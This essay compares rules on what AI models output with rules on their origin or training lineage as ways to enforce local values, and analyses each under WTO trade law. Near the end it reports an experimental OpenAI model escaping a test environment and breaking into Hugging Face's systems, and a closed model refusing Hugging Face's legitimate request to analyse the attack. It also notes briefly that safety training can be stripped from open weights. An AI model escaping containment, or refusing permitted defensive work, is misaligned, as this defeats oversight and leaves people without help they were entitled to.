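# Regulating What AI Models Do or Where They Come From: Two Routes to Local Values

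## Where a model's values come from and what a rule can target

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to write text by training on an enormous collection of it. Only a few countries have companies that can build the most capable models. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, acknowledges in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that other countries mostly have to adapt a model somebody else built.

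Some governments want the adapted model to respect a value particular to their own society. OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates government, according to Albergotti's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026). One person who had worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. A similar concern led a Turkish court to block some of the output of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in July 2025. The authorities said Grok had insulted President Erdogan, religious values and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Such insults carry up to four years in prison there, according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkey blocks X’s Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025).

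A state with this worry can regulate what a model does, whoever built it, or regulate who builds models, where, and from what. To compare the two approaches against the same requirement, consider an imaginary country with a small AI industry and a law against insulting its founder, where most citizens use foreign chatbots. What the law can usefully require depends on where a chatbot's attitude to the founder comes from.

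### How values get into a model

"Values" here need not imply an inner life. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, treat a model's values as the positions that underlie its answers to questions of judgement, and they estimate those positions from the answers themselves. For a topic T, the model's value is

$v_\theta(T)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,p(s\mid x,y,T)\,]$

where θ is the model, x a question on the topic, y the model's answer, and s one of three stances: support, neutral or oppose. In practice they put fifty questions on each topic to the model, collected five answers to each, had another model grade the stance of every answer, and took the average. Somebody could do the same for the founder. A result of 0.60 support, 0.35 neutral and 0.05 oppose would describe a chatbot that mostly praises the founder and now and then does the opposite.

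That number has several causes, which enter at different times. The earliest is pre-training, in which the developer creates a base model by training it to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, much of it from the web. What the model picks up about the founder depends on what people have written, perhaps schoolbooks and state newspapers in the national language and less flattering histories in English. Governments already have some influence over this writing without passing any law on AI. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, argue from six studies that government control of the media affects model output through the training data. In their cross-national audit, models wrote more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though that comparison by itself is only a correlation.

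A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions until post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example requests paired with good answers. They then use preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of answers where one is labeled better. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning largely set the model's values, and did so early. They trained the same small Llama model on two popular datasets and asked it about immigration. With WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, that probability barely changed, while the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration. Later preference optimization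 on a standard dataset changed little, because the "better" and "worse" answers in such datasets tend to express much the same values.

The model can also become more one-sided than its examples. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training sets in which the share of answers typical of one social group ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. When models trained on these sets answered without reasoning first, they leaned further towards the majority group than the training set did, at least on questions the set had covered. If seven in ten examples treat the founder reverently, the model may do so in more than seven answers out of ten.

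Pre-training may help shape a model's values, though some evidence points mainly to post-training. In work by Rozado, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, most conversational models leaned left on political questionnaires, while their base versions stayed comparatively neutral. But base models are poor at answering questionnaires, which may partly explain their neutrality. Bhatia and colleagues themselves allow that pre-training may introduce values, and leave separating its effects from those of post-training to later work.

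Developers often set out their aims for post-training in a written policy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them. Below them are system rules, then instructions from developers (the customers who build products on the model), then instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. The policy affects models mainly because OpenAI trains them to follow it, and OpenAI concedes that they do not yet fully do so. An insult to a dead statesman probably falls low in this ranking. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the model should generally roast him if a user asks, despite a default against abuse. It might well roast the founder on request too, unless a higher instruction forbids it.

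Such an instruction can come from the system prompt, a block of text that the company running the service places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. "Decline requests to insult the founder" would be enough. The company doesn't need to train the model, and it can remove the line as quickly as it added it. Finally, whoever deploys the model can add filters, separate programs that block requests or answers that match something forbidden. A filter doesn't change the model's values, but it keeps the citizen from seeing the insult and may show a notice in its place.

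### What a foreign state can reach

How many of these stages our imaginary country can act on depends on how it gets the model. A hosted service runs on the developer's computers, and users only send requests and receive answers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, the numbers that make it work.

| Stage | Hosted service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
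| Pre-training | Out of reach, apart from the text a country puts online | Fixed in the download; redoing it means building a new model |
| Post-training | Only with the developer's cooperation | Open to any ministry or firm that has a copy |
| Written policy | By negotiation, or by a law the developer decides to obey | No hold on a copy beyond what training has already put into it |
| System prompt | The developer writes its own part; a local firm building on the service adds instructions below it | Whoever runs the copy writes it |
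| Filters | The developer's by law or agreement, a local firm's directly; the state can also block access | Whoever runs the copy adds or removes them |

The Emirati project is an example of the cooperative route for a hosted model. Albergotti reports that OpenAI is adjusting the model through post-training because repeating the pre-training would cost too much. A country with less to offer OpenAI may get no such version, and could then only work with the outer layers and threaten a block.

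Open weights appeal to a country because it can modify the model without anyone's permission, but so can everyone else. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that downstream developers, meaning anyone who modifies a model that another actor built, can remove its safety training at relatively low cost while keeping most of its abilities, and that the original developer has less oversight once the weights are public. The ministry can publish a respectful version of the model, but the state has very little control over other copies, because a student can download the original, or undo the ministry's changes, and run the result at home.

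### Values that most societies share and values that they do not

The resistance a state meets also depends on the value it wants to enforce. Nearly all states ban sexual images of children, though they differ on some cases, such as drawings. A government that demands such a ban from OpenAI is asking for something the company already lists among the red lines for every deployment of its models.

A culturally specific value is one that a society holds or its state requires, and that other societies do not share. Examples include respect for a monarch, the "socialist core values" in China's standard for AI output, and an official account of a war. A state may require values that its people do not hold, so a chatbot tuned to the government's line could be a poor match for the public's views.

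For values of this kind, the developer has other customers who want the opposite, and it may have commitments of its own. OpenAI's localization policy allows language and tone to vary by country, but not the substance or balance of the facts. Where a law requires OpenAI to omit something, the company commits to telling the user what type of information is missing and why. The ban on insulting the founder is probably compatible with this policy, since the chatbot can decline and cite the law. A requirement to teach that the founder won the war of independence single-handed would also protect the founder's memory, but it would make the chatbot affirm a claim rather than stay silent, which the policy would not allow, or at least not without a label on the addition.

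### Conduct rules and provenance rules

A conduct rule is a legal requirement on what a model or AI service outputs or does, regardless of who made the model or where. A provenance rule depends on where the model comes from, which can mean its origin or its lineage, two things people often confuse. Origin is the country to which a law assigns the model, based on the developer's nationality, where the model was trained or who controls it. Lineage is the earlier models, data and training steps that went into the model.

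Researchers also mix origin and lineage. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the cultural values of American and Chinese models, and counted a model as Chinese if an entity in China had developed it and its training text was mainly Chinese. The developer's location concerns origin, and the language of the text concerns lineage. The two matched for most models of the time, but they can differ when a company builds on open weights from another country. If a firm in our imaginary country fine-tunes an American model, the product has domestic origin and largely American lineage.

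### The founder law, written three ways

As a conduct rule, the law might read: *no AI service offered to the public in this country may insult the founder.* The Turkish order against Grok was close to this, since it applied an ordinary insult law to a machine's output. The rule covers foreign and domestic services alike, and the regulator can apply it without knowing how any model was trained. It doesn't restrict foreign models that comply. But it misses anything that never appears as an insult. A chatbot that is always polite about the founder but brings up the founder's failures in every answer complies, and so does one that would insult the founder in reply to a question nobody has yet asked. Compliance can also lapse. Grok's insults came soon after a change to its algorithm, according to Middle East Eye's *Turkey blocks Grok content*. The drafters also have to decide whether a user may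 have a hostile foreign editorial translated, since a version of the rule without exceptions would forbid the translation.

A ban on insulting the founder could be written as a rule on training data, which is a rule on lineage: *no one may offer a model whose training data contain insults to the founder.* This rule targets the cause, so it might prevent insults that nobody has yet drawn out. But removing the text may not remove the behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of pre-training and got models that lacked the knowledge and were slow to regain it under further training. Other groups had filtered out toxic text with much less success, and some of their models became easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents,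 and fails for general propensities, which do not depend on any particular document. This conjecture fits the founder case well. Filtering might keep an obscure scandal about the founder out of a model, but it would not stop a model that can insult anybody from insulting the founder on request. The rule would also exclude well-behaved models whose data happen to include a critical biography or the court records of people convicted under the insult law.

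Distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's outputs, creates a further gap. Liu and colleagues found that a "student" model took on the value preferences of its "teacher" even when the training material contained no explicit questions of opinion. An inspector could read every line of such a dataset, find nothing about the founder, and approve a model that had inherited the teacher's contempt. To close the gap, the rule would also have to cover the teacher and the teacher's data.

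The rule on the maker's nationality is the easiest to write: *only companies owned by citizens may offer AI models to the public.* It is also easy to apply, because it requires only a company register and no testing. But since the rule does not mention the founder, it excludes a foreign chatbot that would always have refused to insult him, and admits a domestic one whose makers took a foreign open-weight model and changed little beyond the name. It protects the founder only if something else is also true, for example that local developers share the national reverence for him, or that they will take care because the courts can punish them.

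A law can combine all of these approaches. Russia's framework law on AI, which President Putin signed in July 2026 (Гончарук, *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*, 2026), creates two privileged categories of large model, "sovereign" and "national". *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) sets out the conditions. The developer of either kind must be a company that is at least half Russian-owned, which is a test of origin. A sovereign model must consist entirely of Russian-made components, while a national one may include foreign components under an open licence; these are tests of lineage. Both must process requests in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. An earlier draft also required training exclusively on Russian data and development solely by Russian citizens, but the government's revision dropped both conditions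 (Meduza, *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, 2026).

The law requires each model to conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", even if the model is Russian-owned and has Russian components. It leaves the government to approve a procedure for deciding whether a model conforms.

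## How trade law treats product standards and rules of origin

Governments have long faced a similar choice over ordinary goods. A country worried about lead in toys can limit the lead in every toy sold there, or ban toys from a country whose factories use a lot of lead paint. Trade law generally allows the limit, but allows the ban only if the importing country can justify it on one of a few listed grounds. Negotiators wrote these rules for goods like toys and tuna, and some of them may not cover AI models. But the rules have led to decades of disputes about when a state may exclude a product because of where it comes from or how it was made, and several concerned moral values that the exporting country did not share.

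### Equal treatment of like products

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has more than 160 members, administers the main global trade treaties. The oldest is the *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (GATT), which 23 countries negotiated in 1947. Under Article I, the "most-favoured-nation" rule, a country that gives an advantage to a product from one foreign country must give the same advantage to the like product from every other member. Under Article III, the "national treatment" rule, once a foreign product has entered a country, the laws on its sale and use must treat it no less favourably than the like domestic product. So if our imaginary country admits Korean toys with a certain amount of lead, it must admit Chinese toys with that amount, and it can't let its own toymakers use more.

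Both rules protect only "like" products, and the GATT does not define "like". Tribunals decide case by case, usually by comparing the products' physical properties, uses, customs category and consumers' tastes. In a dispute over France's ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, held in 2001 that the health danger of asbestos fibres mattered when comparing them with safer substitutes. A difference in the property that a government wants to regulate can therefore make two products unlike. It is hard to say whether a chatbot that insults the founder is "like" one that refuses. They do the same jobs and compete for the same customers, though some customers would care a great deal about the difference. But if two models behave identically, the country can't call them unlike just because one is foreign.

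The GATT does allow one kind of origin rule with an obvious cultural use. Under Article IV, a country may require its cinemas to give national films a minimum share of screen time, calculated over at least a year. It generally may not divide the remaining time among foreign countries. Films count toward the quota based on their origin, regardless of content, so a foreign film does not count even if it praises the country's founder. Article IV covers only films, so a government that wanted a similar quota for chatbots would need other members to agree to a new provision.

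A separate treaty, the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), deals with standards. It defines a technical regulation as a mandatory document that lays down "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". The lead limit would be one. Article 2.1 requires equal treatment of like products, both among foreign countries and between foreign and domestic producers. Article 2.2 forbids regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, even if they treat everybody alike. The tribunal has to consider how bad it would be if the objective went unfulfilled. The article's examples of legitimate objectives include national security, health and the prevention of deceptive practices, but the list is open, so a country could argue for a moral objective too.

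Under Article 2.8, governments should write technical regulations in terms of performance rather than design "wherever appropriate". For example, a rule on fire doors should require a door to hold back a fire for half an hour, rather than require it to be made of five centimetres of oak. The equivalent rule for chatbots would require that a model not insult the founder and let the developer work out how. This favours rules on conduct over rules on lineage. The words "wherever appropriate" leave room for exceptions, and an obvious one could be a product whose performance nobody knows how to test.

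The TBT Agreement also limits how governments test products. A government's checks may be no stricter than necessary to give it adequate confidence that a product meets its requirements, and it may demand only the information necessary for the assessment. A regulator who wanted to inspect a foreign developer's training data would have to explain why testing the finished model's responses was not enough.

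### What rules of origin are for

Rules of origin determine which country a good comes from. Governments need them because other measures depend on a good's origin, such as an extra duty on one country's steel, a "made in" label or a table of trade statistics. The WTO's *Agreement on Rules of Origin* forbids governments to use these rules to pursue trade objectives "directly or indirectly". If a country wants to tax a rival's steel, it has to impose the duty openly and defend it under the GATT. It can't stretch the definition of origin so that a third country's steel counts as the rival's.

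The conditions for origin must also relate to manufacturing or processing. When several countries contribute to a product, its origin under the WTO agreement is the country where the last substantial transformation took place. The rules may not discriminate between foreign countries, regardless of the manufacturer's affiliation. A shoe sewn in Vietnam is normally Vietnamese even if a Taiwanese company owns the factory. The agreement gave members three years to settle on harmonized rules, but they never finished, so each country still applies its own rules within these limits.

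Laws on AI often define origin differently than trade law does. Russia's test, for instance, depends on ownership, regardless of where the work was done. If a government applied such a test to a good, it would have to defend the test as a restriction on who may supply the product, because the test could not serve as a rule of origin.

### Rules on how a product is made

A rule on training data falls between a product standard and a ban by origin. Trade lawyers call it a process rule because it governs how a product is made, even if the method leaves no trace in the product. A law that allows imports of eggs only from uncaged hens is another example, even though those eggs may be indistinguishable from any others.

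The leading disputes concerned fishing. In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and fishing boats caught the tuna by surrounding the dolphins with nets, which drowned many of them. The United States limited how many dolphins its own boats could kill, and banned tuna from countries whose boats killed dolphins at a much higher rate. Mexico complained, and in 1991 a GATT panel ruled in its favor in Tuna–Dolphin. The panel held that Article III covers rules on products, and that the American rules did not affect tuna as a product, since the tuna was the same whether or not dolphins died in catching it. The panel also worried that if a country could shut out goods because it disliked the exporter's conservation policy, it could dictate policy to all its trading partners. GATT members never adopted the report, so it was not binding, but the distinction between product and process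 remained influential.

The Appellate Body was more permissive in the Shrimp–Turtle case of 1998. American law required shrimp boats to fit their nets with a kind of trapdoor that let sea turtles escape, and banned shrimp from countries without a comparable programme. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand objected. The Appellate Body accepted that such a rule could come under the GATT exception for measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, but the United States lost because of how it had applied the rule. It certified whole countries, and in practice only those that had adopted essentially the American programme, so it turned away shrimp caught with the right device if the boat came from an uncertified country. It had also negotiated seriously with some exporters and hardly at all with others. The United States then revised its guidelines to accept comparably effective programmes,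 and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the ban against a further challenge from Malaysia.

A process rule is therefore harder to defend than a product standard, but a government can defend one that allows different ways of meeting its aim. The GATT of 1947 already had an exception for one kind of process rule, restrictions on goods made by prisoners. The TBT Agreement is less clear, because it covers "related" processes and WTO tribunals have not settled how closely a process must relate to the product.

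A lot could depend on that word for AI models. Filtering out text on biological weapons, as O'Brien and colleagues did, changes the knowledge in the finished model, so a rule requiring it would clearly concern the product as well as the process. A ban on insults in the training data could leave the finished model just as able to generate insults about the founder. In that case, the ban would be closer to the rule in Tuna–Dolphin.

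### When a society's values justify a restriction

Article XX of the GATT lists the grounds on which a country may depart from the agreement's other rules. The public morals exception allows measures "necessary to protect public morals", and the WTO's treaty on services has a similar clause that also covers public order. In a dispute about gambling, a WTO panel defined public morals as standards of right and wrong conduct maintained by or on behalf of a community or nation. It accepted that these standards vary between societies depending on their culture, ethics and religion. A culturally specific value can therefore qualify, and our imaginary country would not have to show that people elsewhere revere its founder. The words "on behalf of" may also cover a value that the state promotes and many citizens privately reject, though no WTO ruling has addressed how far a government could rely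 on this.

The country must then pass two tests. In the necessity test, the tribunal first weighs how important the value is, how much the measure does to protect it, and how much the measure restricts trade. The complaining country can then propose alternatives. The measure fails if an alternative restricts trade less, is reasonably available, and still gives the level of protection that the defending country has chosen. An alternative isn't reasonably available if it exists only in theory or would impose an undue burden. Tribunals don't question the chosen level of protection. If the country wants no insults to the founder, the complaining country can't win by proposing an alternative that would let a few through.

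The other test comes from the opening clause of Article XX, which lawyers call the chapeau. It forbids a country from applying its measure as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or as disguised protectionism. In practice, this usually means checking whether the exemptions and enforcement fit the moral reason the government gave.

#### US–Gambling

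Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state with an online betting industry, challenged three American federal laws that prohibited remote gambling. Betting is a service, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applied. The United States had promised to open its gambling market when it listed its commitments in the 1990s, though it said it had never intended to make that promise. A complete prohibition on remote supply broke it.

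The United States defended the ban as a protection of public morals. The panel held that the ban could not be "necessary" because the United States had not first consulted Antigua. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body reversed that finding and held that the three laws were necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. But the United States still failed the test in the opening clause because it could not show that its prohibition applied to domestic and foreign companies alike. Another American statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

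#### China–Publications

China allowed only certain state-owned or state-approved companies to import foreign books, films, recordings and similar products, and these companies also screened the content. *Chinese Import Restrictions on Publications and Entertainment Products* (McGivern, 2009) reports that a panel found the restrictions broke commitments China had made when it joined the WTO, including one to open the import trade to other companies. China argued in its defense that it needed reliable importers to keep out material that would harm public morals.

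The United States, which had brought the case, did not dispute China's right to screen imports. It argued that the government could do the screening itself and let other companies import. The panel agreed that this was a reasonably available alternative, and the Office of the US Trade Representative defended that finding in its appeal brief (USTR 2009). The Appellate Body upheld the finding in December 2009, concluding that China had not shown that limiting who could import was necessary.

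The ruling left China free to reject any film or book it found objectionable, so it may have done little to increase the variety of foreign material in Chinese shops and cinemas. But it threatened a way of censoring that suited the government. While a few state companies handled all imports, they could screen material without publishing clear criteria, which would be harder to keep doing if the government reviewed material from every importer. Of the three disputes, this one is the closest to a law that only citizen-owned companies may offer AI models to the public, because China's rules also restricted the supplier in order to control the content.

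#### EC–Seal Products

In 2009 the European Union banned seal products because many Europeans considered the hunts cruel. The ban had exceptions for traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, for small hunts meant to manage marine resources, and for travellers' personal items. According to *Trade, Animal Welfare, and Indigenous Communities*, all seal products from EU countries came under the marine-management exception and involved fewer than a hundred seals a year. Canada and Norway complained. Almost all of Greenland's products qualified under the Inuit exception, while most Canadian and Norwegian ones did not.

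In 2014 the Appellate Body agreed that the ban was "necessary to protect public morals", according to the WTO's summary of the case. Canada had objected that Europeans tolerated comparable suffering in slaughterhouses and other hunts. The Appellate Body replied that a country need not treat similar moral concerns with equal strictness. So a foreign developer could not defeat our imaginary country's founder law by pointing out that citizens may insult every other dead politician.

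The European Union nevertheless failed the test in the opening clause because of the Inuit exception. *Sealing the Deal*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, gives three reasons. The EU had done nothing to make indigenous hunts less cruel, although cruelty was its stated concern. The exception was worded vaguely enough to let in products from hunts that were really commercial. The EU also could have done more to help Canadian Inuit use the exception. The following year, the EU tied the Inuit exception to animal welfare, dropped the exception for marine management, and kept the ban.

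The defending government lost each of these cases. The United States and the European Union lost over exemptions that they could fix, and China lost over a restriction on importers that it did not need. None of them lost because the tribunal thought its values illegitimate.

### Three AI measures under the same tests

Suppose an AI model counts as a good under trade law. Our imaginary country is considering a standard for what models output, a ban on models from one neighbouring country, and a requirement to train models on local data.

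#### An output standard

Written as a conduct rule, the founder law applies to everybody, so on its face it satisfies Articles I and III of the GATT. A foreign developer could still complain that the standard falls harder on foreign models, for instance because local ones already comply while foreign ones need a special version. Under Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement, tribunals accept a harsher effect on imports if it comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. In the seal case, the Appellate Body declined to read the same allowance into Article III of the GATT, according to the WTO's summary. Under the GATT, the country would therefore have to defend its reasons under Article XX.

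The country would have a decent defence, because the standard directly targets the behaviour that offends people and admits any model that complies. An opponent could propose a milder measure, such as a warning label or a filter on the finished service, instead of changes to the model. A label would not protect citizens as well, since they would still see the insult. A filter might, so the country would be wise to let developers comply by using one.

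Enforcement is the more likely weakness. If the regulator fines foreign developers but ignores a popular chatbot from the state broadcaster that makes the same jokes, the country will be in much the same position as the United States in the WTO gambling dispute, where it could not show that its ban on online betting also applied to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. A vague standard creates a similar risk, because officials can interpret "insult" more strictly for foreign developers than for those they favor.

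#### A ban on models from one country

Now suppose the neighbour's schoolbooks call the founder a war criminal, and the government bans all models from that country. The ban violates Article I, since models from other foreign countries remain on sale, and Article III if it also keeps domestic shops from selling the neighbour's models. Article XI also prohibits most import bans, so the ban is lawful only if an exception applies.

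To use the public morals exception, the government would need evidence that the ban helps protect the founder's reputation, such as evidence that the neighbour's models insult him more often than other models do. The neighbour would propose that officials test each model and exclude only the ones that fail. This is a strong argument after China–Publications, in which China's limits on importers failed because a similar alternative, content review, was available. The government's best reply would be that tests miss too much to give the protection the country has chosen. If that is true, the ban looks more necessary. The case could therefore depend on whether a model's origin predicts its values and whether tests reveal them.

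Even then, the ban would exclude a respectful model because of its country of origin, just as the United States excluded shrimp caught with the right device. That defect caused the American shrimp rule to fail. A company elsewhere could also download an open-weight model from the neighbour, alter it slightly and sell it without restriction. The government would have trouble explaining why it accepted the neighbour's influence in one case but not the other.

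#### A duty to train on local data

The third measure requires that a tenth of every model's training text come from national publishers and archives. It treats foreign and domestic developers alike, and the government can say that it wants models to know the country better. But Article III:5 of the GATT forbids a rule on the "mixture, processing or use of products in specified amounts or proportions" if it requires some of them to come from domestic sources. The drafters had in mind rules such as requiring millers to use a minimum share of local wheat. The ten per cent requirement fits this description if text is a "product". An archive that a publisher sells on a disk may be one, but text that a developer copies from public websites probably isn't.

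The public morals defence would be difficult. In a 2017 dispute, a WTO panel considered a comparable defence of Brazilian tax breaks, some of which favoured digital television equipment made in Brazil. Brazil argued that the programme would widen access to technology and promote social inclusion. The panel accepted these aims as a matter of public morals in Brazil but found that discriminating against imports was not necessary to achieve them. The local-data rule may also contribute little to its aim. If the findings of Bhatia and colleagues hold generally, a developer could train a model on a large amount of local text and then remove most of that text's influence through fine-tuning.

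The government could avoid much of this trouble by dropping the requirement that the text come from local sources. It could instead require adequate coverage of the national language and history, which a library abroad could supply, or require the model to answer questions about them correctly. The second option is a performance standard, the type of rule preferred under Article 2.8 of the TBT Agreement. The government could also digitize its archives and give them away, or subsidize a national developer. Article III:8(b) of the GATT exempts subsidies paid exclusively to domestic producers from the national treatment rule, though a separate agreement on subsidies would still limit them.

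### Is a model a good?

These conclusions are less certain for AI models than for toys, mainly because a model may not be a good. A robot with a model inside it surely is one, but a chatbot that runs on a computer abroad and sends answers over the internet seems much more like a service. *China–Publications* raised the same problem, since a film is both a physical reel and the right to show what is on it. The Appellate Body applied the rules on goods because the reel carried the content. Roessler (2011), in *Appellate Body Ruling in China–Publications and Audiovisual Products*, quotes commentators who wondered how far this reasoning would go, and whether a paper lottery ticket is a good or just an element in the supply of a lottery. Downloaded weights are hard to classify for another reason, since they have no physical carrier but the user keeps a complete working copy.

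*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article, argues that treating all generative AI as a good is legally and strategically untenable, and instead analyses national AI rules as restrictions on services. This seems right for the hosted chatbots that most people use. Because the TBT Agreement expressly excludes services, neither the test in Article 2.2 nor the agreement's preference for performance standards would apply to rules on those chatbots.

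The GATS would apply in their place. It requires a country to treat suppliers from different member countries alike, with some exemptions, but the country must admit foreign suppliers and treat them as well as domestic ones only in the services it has listed. If the founder's country never listed the relevant computer services, it could probably reserve the whole market for national companies, but it would still need an exception to ban only the neighbour's companies. Many countries wrote their lists in the 1990s, so even a country that did list computer services may have to argue, as the United States did over gambling, about whether an old entry covers a new business.

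Rules on origin also differ between goods and services. The Agreement on Rules of Origin covers only goods. For services, the GATS identifies a company's nationality by where it is incorporated and does business, or in some circumstances by who owns or controls it. An ownership test like Russia's is therefore less unusual for a chatbot service than it would be for a physical product.

No WTO panel has yet ruled on a law about AI models, so scholars have to work by analogy. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* examines the EU's AI Act under both treaties, which is prudent while its classification is unsettled. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, describes the WTO's broader debates as mostly about e-commerce, but finds that the committee overseeing the TBT Agreement has been discussing technical regulations on digital products,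 including AI. Azevedo (2025), in *From Transparency to Standards*, considers what the agreement can contribute as AI regulations multiply. The agreement can give members early warning, because a government must notify them of any draft technical regulation that departs from international standards and may significantly affect trade. It must do so while it can still make changes, and must take their comments into account.

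### Security, public purchasing and enforcement

A government that wants to exclude a rival's models may prefer to justify this on security grounds. Article XXI of the GATT lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Unlike Article XX, it has no opening clause against arbitrary discrimination. The words "it considers" suggest that each country can judge for itself what is necessary. In *Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security*, Pinchis-Paulsen traces a renewed dispute over how much discretion these words give, set off by an unprecedented number of WTO cases involving national security.

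Panels have mostly taken a middle position. In 2019, a panel reviewing Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It found that one did, and Russia won. In 2022, another panel considered an American rule, introduced after Beijing tightened its control of Hong Kong, that goods from the territory be labeled as originating in China. The panel found no emergency grave enough to excuse the rule. The United States had adopted this origin rule to make a political point, which is broadly what the Agreement on Rules of Origin is meant to discourage, but the panel decided the case under the GATT's article on marks of origin.

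On this reading, our imaginary country could probably exclude the neighbour's models if the two were close to war, but would find it harder if the neighbour only had a low opinion of the founder. The United States rejects this reading and maintains that panels have no authority to review a country's judgement of its own security.

Governments also have more freedom when they buy for their own use. Article III:8(a) of the GATT exempts products that government agencies buy for governmental purposes and not for commercial resale, and the GATS has a similar exemption. The TBT Agreement leaves official purchasing specifications to a separate procurement agreement, which binds only the members that have signed it. A ministry in a country that has not signed the procurement agreement could therefore insist on a nationally owned chatbot for its own staff with little risk of a WTO case. The exemption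 would not cover a chatbot that the ministry bought to sell subscriptions to the public, and it doesn't let the government tell private companies what to buy.

Finally, a country that breaks the rules may suffer few consequences. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which stops the case, as the United States did with the ruling on Hong Kong labels. Panels still hear cases, and the European Union, China and several dozen other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, under Article 25 of the WTO's rules on disputes. The WTO's (2026) case summaries cover panel reports up to the end of 2025, along with arbitrations of this kind. But a government outside this agreement can still keep a ruling from taking effect by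 appealing it.

Winning didn't help Antigua much, even though the Appellate Body was still working then. The United States kept its gambling laws and began withdrawing the commitment it had broken. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending protection of American intellectual property, up to a value of $21 million a year. Antigua had asked for more than $3 billion.

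## The case for regulating what a model does

Trade law gives governments a reason to prefer product standards over bans based on origin, but people who favour conduct rules for AI usually argue on other grounds. Many of them did so in the United States in the summer of 2026. On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Eleven days later, Moonshot published the weights. American officials accused the company of distilling an American model, which it denied, and considered measures that could have stopped American companies from using Chinese models.

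JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council think tank, replied that regulators and prosecutors "should focus on conduct, not code". Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed a system along these lines, in which testers would examine AI models from every country, before and after release, for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Only models that passed could stay on the American market.

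These writers were thinking of security, but their reasoning also applies to cultural values. On this view, a chatbot harms or offends people through its output, so the law should govern the output. Officials can check the output by asking the chatbot questions. A rule about output treats foreign and domestic models alike, and because it removes only the models that break it, people can still choose among the rest.

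### Harm in the output

Schnapper-Casteras gave the example of a recent security incident in which an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. According to Just Security, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with an American closed model, which misclassified the request as hacking and refused. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. A law that admitted American models and excluded Chinese ones would have allowed the model that carried out the attack but not the one that helped Hugging Face analyse it. Country of origin was a poor guide to harm in this incident, though there are probably others that point the other way.

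Some harms never appear in the outputs a tester could read. For example, a hosted chatbot may pass its users' data to a foreign government, or a model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. Semafor reports that Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, thinks data safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. A rule on outputs would not address who controls the server either.

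The case for regulating what a model does is stronger for cultural offence than for security. An insult to the founder does harm only when somebody reads it, so stopping the model from writing it prevents the offence. The main exception is a slant that can't be detected from any single answer.

Testing whether a model follows a rule is harder when the rule concerns culture. Biologists largely agree on which answers would help somebody make a biological weapon, but a country that doesn't want models to insult its founder has to decide for itself what counts as an insult. It then has to explain this to developers who may never have heard of the founder.

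### The same rule for foreign and domestic developers

The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on the technology, covers foreign developers on the same terms as European ones. *Article 2* applies the Act to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. It also covers companies outside the EU that provide or use an AI system if the system's output is for use inside the EU. In the preamble, *Recital 21 Application to providers and deployers* says the equal treatment is meant to ensure a "level playing field" and protect people's rights effectively. *Recital 22* says the wider reach is meant to prevent evasion. Without it, a European company could send data to a contractor abroad, have the contractor run a high-risk system there, and get back the results without the system entering the EU.

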